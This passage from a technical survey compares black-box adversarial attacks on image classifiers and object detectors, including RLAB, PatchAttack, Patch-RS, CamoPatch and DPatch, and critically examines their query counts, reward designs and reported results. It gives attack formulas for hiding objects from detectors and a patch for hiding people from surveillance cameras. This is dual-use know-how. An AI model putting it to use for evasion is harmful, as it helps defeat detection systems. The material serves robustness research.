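Each additional noisy square also adds less to the total L2 distance, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of squares. At the standard noise level, a variance of 0.005, one square of 12 colour values has an L2 distance of √(12 × 0.005), or about 0.245. Going from one noisy square to two adds 0.10, but going from 100 to 101 adds only 0.012. The same shift in probabilities therefore gets about eight times the reward late in the attack. A step that clears noise from squares with several layers of it could reduce the total distance, and the formula as written would then turn a gain in PD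 into a negative reward.

### The agent and the clean-up

RLAB's agent uses a dueling deep Q-network instead of REINFORCE. The network estimates a value Q for each action, which is the reward expected from taking it now plus the rewards expected afterwards. The agent tends to choose the action with the highest Q. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.95, so a reward 20 steps away has about a third of its full weight.

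"Dueling" means that the network splits its estimate into two parts, one for the value of the situation, whatever the agent does next, and one for the advantage of each action. If the situation is worth 10 and clearing two squares has an advantage of 1, that action has a Q-value of about 11. In many situations all the actions are almost equally good, so the network can learn their shared value once instead of separately for each action.

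The attacker trains the network by comparing each estimate with what happened next. If an action with an estimated value of 11 brings a reward of 3 and the best action in the new situation has an estimated value of 10, the improved estimate is 3 + 0.95 × 10 = 12.5. Training moves the old estimate towards this number. The network's input consists of the two sorted lists, the class probabilities and the L2 distances of the last four steps.

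Unlike the agents in PatchAttack and in Wei and colleagues' attack, RLAB's agent keeps what it has learned from earlier images. Sarkar and colleagues trained it on 80% of the ImageNet validation set (40,000 images) and tested it on images from the remaining 20%. The query counts they report exclude training. RLAB came two years before *Adversarial Agents* (2025), which describes an attacker that improves with experience as missing from existing work.

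The agent's contribution appears modest. When Sarkar and colleagues replaced its choices with a fixed, tuned number of squares, the average number of queries rose from 169 to 210 and the average L2 distance from 4.03 to 5.62. Both versions used the sorted lists to pick the squares.

Once the label is wrong, a clean-up step removes unnecessary noise. It repeatedly restores the square that reduces the L2 distance most for the least change in class probabilities, as long as the label stays wrong. The final distance therefore depends on both the agent's choices and the clean-up.

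### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images and allowed 3,500 queries per image. The results for untargeted attacks on Inception-V3 and VGG-16 come from *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023), and the other results come from the 2025 paper.

| Images and target | Attack | Reported queries | Average L2 | Success rate |
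|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 178 | 2.48 | 100% |
| ImageNet, Inception-V3 | Untargeted | 132 | – | 100% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | Untargeted | 98 | – | 100% |
| ImageNet, Inception-V3 | Targeted | 180 | – | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 60 | 1.3 | 100% |

All three targets are convolutional networks from 2014 or 2015. On ResNet-50, the largest L2 distance was 4.74, just under the limit of 5 that several rival attacks use. The average was 2.48, which corresponds to about 100 squares with one layer of noise each, or 0.8% of the pixels. The average on CIFAR-10 was lower, at 1.3, but it corresponds to about 28 of 256 squares, or 11% of the image.

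Sarkar and colleagues exclude failed attacks from every average except the success rate. This has no effect when the success rate is exactly 100%, but it matters when comparing attacks that sometimes fail. If an attack needed 178 queries on 95% of images and used the full budget of 3,500 on the rest, its average would be 178 without the failures and 344 with them.

The reported L2 distances are hard to reconcile. For the main setting, the 2023 papers report an average of about 4.0 and the 2025 paper reports 2.48, even though the square size and noise level are the same. In the tables that compare noise levels and square sizes, only the row for the main setting changed between the two versions, so the newer tables may mix results from different versions of the attack. The average number of queries for this setting is 166 in one table of the 2025 paper and 178 in others. That paper also gives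 0.07 as the largest change to any value, but this is the standard deviation of the noise, and the largest change over a thousand or so noisy values should be about three times that.

A comparison with PatchAttack is even less reliable. Sarkar and colleagues contrast RLAB's average L2 distance of 4.03 with 191 for PatchAttack, but the 191 comes from a single picture that took 22,500 queries. In Yang and colleagues' untargeted attacks, textures covered about 5% of the image or less on average. Changing every value in 5% of the image from 0 to 1 would produce an L2 distance of only 87. Either the example must be extreme, or the measurement used a different scale for pixel values.

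A lower L2 distance doesn't always mean less damage, either. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of agent to make test images with noise on sensitive squares, then multiplied the noise by up to five. It compared these images with ImageNet-C, a standard set of photographs with ordinary distortions over the whole picture. At the highest noise level, the agent's images had an average L2 distance of 58.8, compared with 99.3 for ImageNet-C, but the ten classifiers tested, most of them trained for robustness, lost more accuracy on the agent's images.

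### Other distortions and noise levels

RLAB can use other types of distortion in place of noise. In the 2025 tests on ResNet-50, every type reached 100% success, but the types differed widely in how many steps they took and how much they distorted the image.

| Distortion of a square | Reported queries | Average L2 | Largest L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 166 | 2.48 | 4.74 |
| Slightly darker | 266 | 3.93 | 6.94 |
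| Gaussian blur | 201 | 5.33 | 9.30 |
| Half the pixels dropped | 75 | 13.58 | 21.16 |

Dropping pixels needs the fewest queries and causes the most distortion because each step changes the image so much. Strengthening one type of distortion involves the same trade-off. Doubling the blur width reduced the number of queries from 201 to 134 but raised the average L2 distance from 5.33 to 9.63.

The pattern is less regular for noise. Raising the variance from 0.0005 to 0.01 cut the queries from 981 to 123, but the average L2 distance rose from 4.42 to 5.31, fell to 2.48 at the standard level of 0.005, and then rose to 6.24. Sarkar and colleagues write that higher noise increased the final distance, which is true only if their standard level is left out.

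### What counts as a query?

RLAB's query count leaves out most of the work a remote attacker would have to do. It ranks 12,544 squares by their separate effects on the classifier. A black-box attacker has to submit a separate image for each square, so testing them all once takes 12,544 queries, more than three times the budget of 3,500 queries.

Sarkar and colleagues describe this test as a "one-shot filter operation" that a graphics processor performs in parallel, and they use "steps" and "queries" almost interchangeably. They probably count each step, including its whole sensitivity test, as one query. The CIFAR-10 result supports this reading, since the reported average of 60 queries is too small for even one test of 256 squares. Running the images in parallel saves time for someone who has the model on their own machine, but a remote service would still receive and charge for each image.

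It's less certain how often the test runs. The paper's pseudocode puts it before the main loop, which would mean once per photograph. But the 2023 text puts it at every step, and the method needs up-to-date lists to identify noise that is no longer useful. At $2.40 per thousand predictions, as before, the reported number of predictions for an average attack on ResNet-50 would cost 43 cents. With one sensitivity test per photograph, the attack would cost about $31, and with a test at every step, about $5,400. The clean-up would add more.

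The size of the squares greatly affects the number of these uncounted queries. The last column of this table multiplies the reported queries by the number of squares, on the assumption that every step tests every square.

| Square size | Squares in the grid | Reported queries | Average L2 | Images submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12,544 | 178 | 2.48 | 2.2 million |
| 4 × 4 | 3,136 | 197 | 11.29 | 618,000 |
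| 8 × 8 | 784 | 188 | 17.52 | 147,000 |
| 16 × 16 | 196 | 133 | 32.16 | 26,000 |
| 32 × 32 | 49 | 114 | 63.45 | 5,600 |

The smallest squares cause by far the least distortion and, by the reported count, need only about 60 more queries than the largest. However, they require 400 times as many images. With the largest squares, a remote attacker would pay about $13 per photograph, but the L2 distance would be more than twice that of the solid 3% patch. Changing every value in the picture by 0.16 would produce a distance of 63.45.

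## Does reinforcement learning do better than simpler search?

Researchers who use reinforcement learning for patch attacks usually justify it by saying that it saves queries. Yang and colleagues compared PatchAttack's agent with a random walk, Wei and colleagues compared theirs with five earlier attacks, and the agent did better in both cases. But later attacks without an agent have outperformed PatchAttack. Many of these attacks also use prior knowledge, such as textures or surrogate models, and most published comparisons change both the prior knowledge and the search method at once.

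### The agent against a random walk

Yang and colleagues used Fawzi and Frossard's Metropolis walk to search the same options as their agent, first with plain rectangles and then with the texture dictionary. Each cell of this table gives the result against ResNet-50 for the walk, then for the agent. The result is the classifier's remaining accuracy for untargeted attacks, where lower is better for the attacker, and the success rate for targeted attacks.

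| Patches and goal | Result | Average area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangles, untargeted | 0.4% / 0.0% | 18.05% / 6.57% | 10,000 / 9,659 |
| Coloured rectangles, untargeted | 0.2% / 0.0% | 16.88% / 5.41% | 10,000 / 9,681 |
| Coloured rectangles, targeted | 24.8% / 25.9% | 69.63% / 18.45% | 50,000 / 28,361 |
| Textures, untargeted | 1.1% / 0.3% | 5.42% / 5.06% | 3,522.5 / 1,137 |
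| Textures, targeted | 99.8% / 99.7% | 10.89% / 9.97% | 14,345 / 8,643 |

With rectangles, the agent achieves about the same result while covering roughly a third as much area in the untargeted tests and a quarter as much in the targeted one. This is clearly better, but the baseline is weak. A Metropolis walk often accepts changes for the worse. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.8, it still takes the step 89% of the time. Yang and colleagues keep the best of all its samples, but many of those samples can be far from any good solution. A search that accepts only improvements would be a harder test.

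With textures, the agent's main advantage is that it uses fewer queries, and part of this may come from when each method stops. The untargeted attack allows 10,000 queries and four patches, or 2,500 queries per patch, while the targeted attack allows 50,000 queries and ten patches, or 5,000 per patch. Over 1,000 images, the walk's averages imply totals of exactly 1,409 × 2,500 and 2,869 × 5,000 queries, as expected if the walk always used its full allowance for a patch before checking whether to add another. It would then have placed 1.41 and 2.87 patches per image on average, which fits the measured areas if some patches overlap. The agent's untargeted average of 1,137 queries is less than half the allowance for one patch, so the agent must often have stopped earlier.

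If this reading is right, the walk may have found many of its successful patches long before it stopped. The agent still does slightly better on area and remaining accuracy, but the threefold difference in queries is weak evidence about which method searches better.

The textures made a much larger difference than the agent. They raised the walk's targeted success from 24.8% to 99.8% and cut the covered area from about 70% to 11%. Replacing the walk with the agent changed targeted success by at most about one percentage point. Yang and colleagues also attribute the similar accuracy and area of the two textured attacks to the dictionary.

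### Eleven queries on FaceNet

The most impressive figure for reinforcement learning is the average of 11 queries that Wei and colleagues report on FaceNet. They compare their method with five others. GenAP makes a patch on surrogate models and never queries the target. ZO-AdaMM keeps the patch in place and estimates pixel gradients from queries. RHDE uses an evolutionary search to move a sticker with a fixed pattern. The other two, introduced earlier, are PatchAttack and a version of Rao and colleagues' alternating attack that Wei and colleagues adapted to the black-box setting by estimating its gradients from queries.

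| Attack | FaceNet, untargeted: success | Queries | CosFace50, targeted: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAP | 58.50% | 0 | 24.25% | 0 |
| ZO-AdaMM | 65.79% | 1,972 | 39.16% | 3,106 |
| RHDE | 48.82% | 408 | 35.64% | 577 |
| Rao and colleagues, adapted | 76.82% | 1,105 | 38.66% | 2,624 |
| PatchAttack | 94.54% | 1,204 | 35.56% | 3,878 |
| Wei and colleagues | 96.65% | 11 | 40.08% | 77 |

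PatchAttack and the attack in the last row both use reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain why PatchAttack needs 109 times as many queries on FaceNet. On the harder task, PatchAttack does worse than three attacks that have no agent, though it trails RHDE by less than 0.1 points.

The surrogate models are a more likely explanation. GenAP, which makes its patches on other face models, fooled FaceNet 58.5% of the time without any queries. The agent's results also depend heavily on its surrogates. In untargeted attacks on ArcFace50, going from FaceNet alone to three surrogates raised its success rate from 16.89% to 72.09% and cut its queries from 80 to 27.

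The opposite test, with the same surrogates but no learning agent, is missing. The agent's first five queries come before any update, so they amount to random search, and 11 queries allow only two updates. If each surrogate-made patch at a random position had an independent 20% chance of fooling the target, ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time without any learning. With the full budget of 250 queries, a 2% chance per attempt would give a 99% success rate. Real attempts aren't independent, because some faces resist almost every patch, but the example shows that a high success rate after a few queries is not evidence of learning.

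### What a query count leaves out

Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues argue that results are comparable only when the attackers have similar access and constraints. The attack by Wei and colleagues uses surrogate models and scores, so its query count isn't directly comparable with that of an attack that uses only scores.

The query count also omits the roughly 5,000 surrogate gradients computed for an attack that makes 11 queries. Moving that work to the attacker's own machine is an advantage if the target charges for each prediction or monitors for suspicious requests. But the attacker needs good models for the same task. These are easy to find for face recognition, but may not exist for a specialised industrial classifier. The count also excludes the work of building PatchAttack's texture dictionary, although one dictionary can be used for many attacks.

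The average query counts also depend on how failed attacks are treated. If Wei and colleagues' averages included failed attacks at the full 250 queries each, the average for FaceNet would rise from 11 to about 19, which is still very low. For targeted attacks on CosFace50, most of which fail, it would rise from 77 to about 181.

Chen and colleagues' attack starts with a large patch and shrinks it. They count only the queries made until the patch reached its smallest size. An attacker can't know at that point that the patch won't shrink further, so a real attack would probably keep making queries.

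### Random search without a dictionary

Patch-RS, the patch attack in *Sparse-RS*, searches for a patch without an agent, surrogate or texture dictionary. It starts with a black square, covers it with 1,000 smaller squares of random size and colour, and puts it at a random position. Each colour channel is either 0 or 1, so only eight colours are possible. In an untargeted attack, the search then repeats a five-step cycle in which four steps recolour a random square inside the patch and the fifth moves the whole patch.

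After each change, the attacker queries the target and calculates the correct class's raw score minus the highest score of any other class. The attacker keeps the change if this margin falls and undoes it otherwise. The attack stops when the margin drops below zero, because the classifier is then wrong.

The search takes smaller steps over time. In a 20 × 20 pixel patch, the recoloured squares are about 13 pixels wide at first, 9 after ten iterations and 6 after 50. On a 224-pixel image, the patch can at first move up to 168 pixels in each direction, and this limit shrinks steadily to zero. Near the end, the search changes one colour channel of one pixel at a time.

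*Sparse-RS* compares Patch-RS with PatchAttack on 500 ImageNet images, using the same patch size and query limit for both. Untargeted patches cover 0.8% of the image and are limited to 10,000 queries, while targeted patches cover 3.2% and are limited to 50,000. The query averages include failed attacks. The last two columns show Rao and colleagues' attack with gradients estimated from queries and with true gradients.

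| Target and goal | PatchAttack: success (queries) | Patch-RS: success (queries) | Estimated gradients | True gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, untargeted | 46.1% (6,085) | 87.8% (2,160) | 55.1% | 98.3% |
| ResNet, untargeted | 49.0% (5,722) | 79.5% (2,808) | 40.6% | 82.2% |
| VGG, targeted | 5.1% (29,934) | 72.7% (22,912) | 23.9% | 99.4% |
| ResNet, targeted | 6.0% (31,690) | 55.6% (30,290) | 18.4% | 94.8% |

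Patch-RS outperforms PatchAttack in every comparison, by 30 to 68 percentage points. In the untargeted attack on ResNet, it comes within three points of the attack with access to the gradients.

The test puts PatchAttack at a disadvantage because it allows only one small patch, whereas Yang and colleagues normally add patches until the attack succeeds. Yang and colleagues supplied the settings for the untargeted attack, but the *Sparse-RS* team chose those for the targeted one. Too little training probably doesn't explain PatchAttack's low success, since the budgets allowed up to 25 updates per image in the untargeted attack and 50 in the targeted one, several times the averages in PatchAttack's original experiments.

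The content of the patches probably matters more. PatchAttack can only cut a small square from one of 30 textures, while Patch-RS can eventually set every pixel. The attack that uses estimated gradients supports this explanation, since it can also set every pixel and beat PatchAttack by 12 to 19 points in the targeted tests. Patch-RS beat the estimated-gradient attack by a much wider margin. That gap is better evidence about search, because both attacks choose the position and the pixels freely. It shows that a simple random search can beat gradient estimation, but it doesn't test a reinforcement learning agent with the same freedom.

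### Evolving circles and rectangles

Evolutionary search similarly alters existing solutions at random and keeps the better ones. *CamoPatch* (Williams and Li, 2023) builds each patch from semi-transparent coloured circles. Seven numbers describe a circle: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. A patch of 100 circles therefore has 700 numbers to search over, compared with 4,800 for a 40 × 40 patch whose pixels are set individually.

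In each pattern step, the search adds a little random noise to these numbers and compares the new patch with the old one. If both fool the classifier, the search keeps the patch with the smaller L2 distance from the part of the photograph underneath. It chooses the position by simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse position early on but rarely does later. This lets the patch leave a poor area even if the first move away makes the attack slightly weaker. The probability of accepting a worse position is exp(−dk/t), where d is the increase in loss, k the iteration and t a starting temperature. With d = 0.1 and t = 0.3, this is 72% at the first iteration and under 4% at the tenth.

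Williams and Li tested the attack on six ImageNet classifiers, including the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and compared it with other attacks, including Patch-RS and PatchAttack. They report that it performed comparably or better with a smaller L2 distance, so an attacker can also make patches less conspicuous without a reinforcement learning agent.

Chen and colleagues use differential evolution on rectangles filled with part of a photograph of the chosen class. Four coordinates describe each rectangle. The attack keeps ten of them and makes a new one by adding the difference between two to the best, then shifting each coordinate by −1, 0 or 1 at random:

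```
                    top   left   bottom   right     pixels covered
best rectangle       60     50      160     170     12,000
difference          + 4    − 2      − 3       0
random shift          0    + 1        0     − 1
new rectangle        64     49      157     169     11,160
```

The attacker then submits the photograph with the new rectangle. The new rectangle replaces the largest of the ten if it is smaller and the target still returns the chosen class. The search starts with large rectangles that already work and gradually shrinks them, so it needs only the label.

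*Patch of Invisibility* (2023) also combines an evolutionary search with existing knowledge, in this case an image generator trained on ImageNet. The search adjusts the generator's input instead of the patch's pixels, which keeps the patch looking natural.

### When the target returns only a label

Chen and colleagues also tested PatchAttack and Patch-RS with this restriction. They converted each label into artificial scores, because both attacks take scores as input. On ResNet-152, the patches covered about 10% of the image in the untargeted test and 24% in the targeted one.

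| Attack | Untargeted success (queries) | Targeted success (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | 55.4% (4,754) | 0.1% (49,950) |
| PatchAttack | 84.8% (2,768) | 82.0% (12,614) |
| Chen and colleagues | 100% (1,350) | 100% (1,262) |

When the attacker sees only labels, PatchAttack easily beats Patch-RS. The gap is also large for targeted attacks on ViT-B/16, where PatchAttack succeeds 71.8% of the time and Patch-RS 0.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to PatchAttack's textures. Patch-RS improves by accepting small gains, but labels alone don't reveal any gain until the predicted label changes. PatchAttack starts with patterns from the target class, so one of the first patches it tries may succeed.

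The agent's learning probably contributes little to the 82%, because the missing scores limit it too. In the targeted attack, every unsuccessful draw gets the same reward, and once the baseline matches that reward, the REINFORCE update is zero. Until its first success, the agent therefore learns almost nothing and draws from the dictionary roughly at random. If the attack stops at that success, random draws without any learning would succeed about as often.

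The evolutionary attack uses prior knowledge even more directly, because its targeted patches cover 23.8% of the picture with part of a real photograph of the chosen class. If about a quarter of the image shows a recognisable toaster, "toaster" is a reasonable answer, so a success rate of 100% is partly a result of counting such answers as errors.

### Starting again or learning from earlier images

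The agents in PatchAttack and in the attack by Wei and colleagues start from scratch on each image, so they do the same job as random or evolutionary search. An agent trained once and reused could learn from earlier images where to look on a new one, which these methods can't do.

Sarkar and colleagues tested this with RLAB, but RLAB adds scattered noise instead of a patch. The attack in *Adversarial Agents* is also designed to improve with experience. Among patch attacks, Li and Ji's generator and the position network by Wei, Ruan and colleagues apply what they learned from earlier images to new ones, but neither is a reinforcement learning agent.

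Reusing a trained agent reduces the total number of queries only if it later saves more than its training used. Sarkar and colleagues report that RLAB's agent used 41 fewer queries per image than an attack with a fixed, tuned number of squares. If training used each of its 40,000 images once, at the finished agent's average of 169 queries, it would have taken about 6.8 million queries, and the attacker would have to attack about 165,000 images to save that many. This calculation ignores the agent's reduction in distortion, and an attacker who trained the agent on their own model wouldn't need to send the training queries to the target.

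### The missing control

Replacing the agent with random search while keeping the prior knowledge would show what the agent adds. For the attack by Wei and colleagues, this might only require setting the agent's learning rate to zero, so that it never updates its policy. The surrogates, their 150 optimisation rounds, the permitted positions and the limit of 250 queries would stay the same. An untrained network may still prefer some positions by accident, so a second control should draw positions uniformly at random.

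For PatchAttack, the control would choose the position, texture and cut at random, with the same patch sizes and rule for adding patches. It would also have to stop at the first success, which the random walk apparently didn't do. Both tests should count failed attacks and repeat the search with several random seeds, as *Sparse-RS* does.

On FaceNet, the agent and the random draws would probably perform alike in untargeted attacks, because most of these attacks end before the agent has learned much. Targeted attacks on CosFace50 would be more informative because they give the agent more time to learn. If the agent did better than random draws there, the next comparison should be with a greedy search that keeps the best position so far and tries others near it, because that method also uses the results of earlier queries but has no network to train.

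## What has to change when the target is an object detector?

When a patch lowers a classifier's probability for the correct class, the probability of some other class has to rise. An object detector scores hundreds or thousands of boxes separately and can also report no objects. A patch can therefore hide an object from the detector without making it look like something else, but it has to suppress the score of every box that could detect the object.

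### How a detector arrives at its list

Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, introduced YOLO, a one-stage detector that produces all its boxes in a single pass through one network. It divides the image into 7 × 7 cells, and each cell predicts two boxes, which makes 98. Each box has a confidence value. Training pushes this value towards zero where there is no object, and otherwise towards the overlap between the box and the real object. Each cell also estimates which class an object there would belong to. The final score combines the two:

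```
score(box, class)  =  Pr(class | object) × confidence(box)
```

A box with a class probability of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8 gets a score of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and an attacker can reduce the score by lowering either factor. YOLOv2, the target of several early patches, predicts five boxes per grid cell, and its confidence value is called objectness. Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so a 416 × 416 image gets 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 boxes.

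mAP measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU). If two 100 × 100 pixel boxes are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover, so their IoU is 0.67.

Several boxes often fit the same object, so the detector has to remove duplicates. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues, in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, describe how YOLOv2 does this. It first discards every box whose objectness is below a fixed threshold, then applies non-maximum suppression. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, discards the boxes that overlap it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the remaining boxes. A limit of 0.5 would leave only the higher-scoring of the two shifted boxes, while a limit of 0.7 would leave both.

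Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector introduced by Ren, He and colleagues in *Faster R-CNN* (2015), filters its boxes earlier. A region proposal network starts with nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes at each position of a coarse grid. An image of 1,000 × 600 pixels has about 20,000 anchors. The network adjusts each one and estimates whether it contains an object of any kind. Suppression at an IoU of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 proposals, and a second stage classifies the best few hundred and refines their boxes. *DPatch* counts all of the roughly 20,000 anchors as classified regions when it argues that a patch made for classifiers can't handle so many, but the second stage classifies far fewer.

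A patch can defeat Faster R-CNN at either stage. It can lower an object's proposal score until the object never reaches the second stage, or it can change the class that the second stage assigns. In the VGG-16 version, each proposal depends on a window about 228 pixels wide, so a patch outside that window can't change the proposal's score. That patch could still push a weak proposal out of the top few hundred by creating stronger ones. The original YOLO has no such distance limit, because every box depends on features from the whole image.

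The transformer detector DETR, by Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, uses neither anchors nor suppression. It has a fixed number of slots, many more than the objects in a typical image, and each slot returns either a box with a class or the answer "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairs with the lowest total cost. For each pair, the cost is the box error minus the probability of the correct class. Suppose two slots both find the same sign:

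| | Probability of "sign" | Box error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Slot 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

Training pairs slot 1 with the sign and pushes slot 2 towards "no object". The slots exchange information through self-attention, which lets the network learn to remove duplicates itself, according to *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020). In a later version, *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) replaced the one-to-one pairing with a rule based on overlap, which made the detector faster to train and more accurate.

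An attacker targeting YOLO or Faster R-CNN should therefore expect each reported box to have high-confidence duplicates that the detector does not report. DETR's training discourages such duplicates, but if a patch suppresses the slot that reported an object, another slot may still report it.

### When the next box takes over

Suppose a detector has three overlapping candidate boxes for one stop sign, with scores of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.40, and reports only boxes that score at least 0.5. In the clean image, the threshold removes the 0.40 box and non-maximum suppression removes the 0.81 box, so the detector reports one sign at 0.92.

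An attacker now trains an agent with a reward that depends only on the reported box's score, and the agent finds a patch that lowers that score to 0.30. The box falls below the threshold and no longer suppresses other boxes, so the 0.81 box survives and the detector still reports the sign.

This table compares that patch (A) with two others under three possible rewards.

| | Scores of the three boxes | Sign reported? | Drop in first box | Drop in maximum | Drop in mean |
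|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.92, 0.81, 0.40 | Yes | – | – | – |
| Patch A | 0.30, 0.81, 0.40 | Yes | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Patch B | 0.45, 0.44, 0.42 | No | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Patch C | 0.55, 0.05, 0.05 | Yes | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

A reward on the first box favours patch A, and a reward on the mean favours patch C, but the detector still finds the sign with either patch. Only a reward on the maximum favours patch B. The detector misses the sign exactly when the sign's highest score falls below the threshold, so the maximum is the natural quantity to reduce.

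For a white-box attacker, the maximum has the drawback that its gradient comes from one box at a time. The optimiser may push that box down, find another on top and have to start on that one. An alternative is to add up only the part of each score that lies above the threshold:

```
L  =  Σ max(0, s_i - 0.5)
```

This loss is 0.73 for the clean image, 0.31 for patch A, 0.05 for patch C and zero for patch B. It includes every box whose score is not yet low enough.

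A black-box attacker usually can't compute this sum or the mean, because the detector returns only the boxes left after suppression. On the clean image, the attacker sees the box at 0.92 but not the one at 0.81. The maximum is still available, since suppression never removes the highest-scoring box. But once every box scores below the threshold, the detector returns an empty list, and the attacker can't tell a highest score of 0.49 from one of 0.01.

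### A reward for each goal

A patch might hide an object from a detector, make the detector report an object that isn't there, change an object's label, or spoil the detector's output everywhere. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) credits the first physical patch attack on detectors to a study of stop signs that tested the first two, called disappearance and creation attacks.

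In the rewards below, s_i(c) is the score of box i for class c, and b_i is its position. N is the set of boxes near the attacked object, for example those whose IoU with the object's true box is at least 0.5. A maximum over no boxes counts as zero.

```
hide        r  =  s_clean - max over N of s_i(c)
mislabel    r  =  max over N of s_i(c') - max over N of s_i(c)
invent      r  =  max over all boxes of s_i(c') × IoU(b_i, b')
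spoil all   r  =  -1/n × Σ over n objects of [ max over N_k of s_i(c_k) ]
```

The first reward is the drop in the object's best score. It counts only nearby boxes, so that a high score for another object of the same class doesn't mask the drop. But this restriction also lets the reward rise while the detector still reports a sign, because the sign's box leaves N if the patch makes the detector draw it too far to the left.

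To mislabel an object, the patch has to leave a box in the right place and change its class from c to c'. A white-box attacker can use the class loss −ln p(c') for this. Hoory and colleagues attached screens showing patches to a car and filmed it from a wide range of angles. YOLOv2 failed to report a car in up to 90% of video frames, but labels such as "truck" or "bus" are of little use to the attacker because the detector has still detected a vehicle. The researchers then changed the loss to favour labels unrelated to cars, and success by that standard reached 72%.

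The reward for creating a false object is a box's score multiplied by its overlap (IoU) with b', the place where the object should appear. A box with a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.6 has a reward of 0.54, while one with a score of 0.7 and an IoU of 0.9 has a reward of 0.63. If the location doesn't matter, the attacker can leave out the overlap.

When the attacker wants to spoil every detection, the reward averages the best remaining score over the n objects in the image, with N_k as the boxes near object k. False boxes don't increase this reward, so an attacker who also wants to flood the output with them needs a separate term. With white-box access, a simpler option is to increase the loss used to train the detector, which already combines errors in class, position and confidence.

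### DPatch makes the patch the only object

*DPatch* set the pattern for later work by attacking the class and the position of boxes together. Its two objectives are

```
untargeted:  P  =  argmax over p of  E[ L(paste(p, x, s); true classes, true boxes) ]
targeted:    P  =  argmin over p of  E[ L(paste(p, x, s); chosen class, patch box) ]
```

Here L is the detector's training loss and s is a random shift of the patch. In the targeted version, the attacker replaces the image's labels with a single label giving the patch's position, its size and the chosen class. The optimiser then changes the patch's pixels to make the detector's output match this false label. If it succeeds completely, the detector classifies the patch as, say, a television and detects nothing else in the image.

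The paper's description of training doesn't quite match the first formula, because it says that untargeted patches use the same kind of false label, with the class number set to 0. The paper also calls DPatch a black-box attack, but making the patch requires gradients, so the term fits only the tests of a finished patch on another detector.

On the VOC 2007 dataset, a targeted 20 × 20 pixel patch reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 network from 75.10% to 0.98%. According to the paper's text, untargeted patches reduced mAP to zero on both Faster R-CNN and YOLO, but the results for the 20 classes average 2.90% and 3.4%, respectively. The zero for YOLO, which MohajerAnsari and colleagues repeat in their summary, is probably a mistake.

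The patch's effectiveness depended heavily on its target class. After 200,000 training iterations, patches targeting "cow" and "tv" reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0.38% and 0.98%, while those targeting "bike" and "boat" reduced it only to 24.72% and 33.50%. Patch size mattered much less. Enlarging the "cow" patch from 20 × 20 to 80 × 80 pixels, 16 times the area, lowered mAP only from 0.38% to 0.29%. With the "bike" patch, the class loss fell almost to zero after about 100,000 iterations while the box loss stayed high, so the detector recognised a bicycle but drew its box in the wrong place. *DPatch* counts this as a success because the aim was to disable the detector.

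To find out why the patches worked, *DPatch* counted the detectors' candidate regions in different parts of the image. The regions were spread over the whole image when there was no patch, but gathered in the upper left corner when the patch was placed there.

*On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) pointed out a serious flaw in these results. The optimiser never limited the patch's pixels to values between 0 and 1, so the finished patches contain values that no real image can hold. Lee and Kolter repeated the attack on YOLOv3 with and without this limit, and compared it with their own patch, which maximises the training loss for the true boxes. In the tests with the limit, the patches measured 80 to 120 pixels on each side in a 416 × 416 image, or 3.7% to 8.3% of its area, and appeared at random positions.

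| Pixels limited to 0–1 | mAP, confidence threshold 0.001 | mAP, threshold 0.1 | mAP, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 55.4% | 50.3% | 40.9% |
| DPatch | 39.6% | 34.7% | 26.8% |
| Lee and Kolter's patch | 13.8% | 10.4% | 7.2% |

In the limited test, DPatch did only slightly better than a random image. Without the limit, it had reduced mAP to 9.21% at the lowest threshold, though with a patch fixed at 120 pixels in the top left corner. Most of its effect therefore seems to depend on impossible colours, or on having to work in only one place, which is easier.

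Lee and Kolter suspect that the false label is the cause. The patch's centre lies in a single cell of YOLO's grid, and the box responsible for that cell dominates the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch, continuing to report the other objects adds little to the loss. The original YOLO's training loss shows how this could happen. If the detector reports a horse with a confidence of 0.9 and the label contains none, the loss includes the confidence error at half weight, 0.5 × 0.9² ≈ 0.41, but nothing for the horse's class or the position of its box. In Lee and Kolter's version, every real object contributes to the loss, which increases most when the detector misses them all.

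Their printed patch suppressed detection of objects it didn't touch, which they believe no earlier physical patch had done. But it had less effect on distant objects and failed on some objects detected with very high confidence.

### Hiding a person

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, set themselves a narrower goal, which was to hide a person who holds a patch of about 40 × 40 centimetres. People are harder to cover than stop signs because their clothes, size and posture vary. The attack therefore runs YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians, takes the boxes it finds and puts the patch at a fixed place relative to each box. Before pasting, it randomly changes the patch's scale, brightness and contrast, adds noise, and rotates it by up to 20 degrees. The optimiser then reduces

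```
L  =  α × L_print + β × L_smooth + L_obj
```

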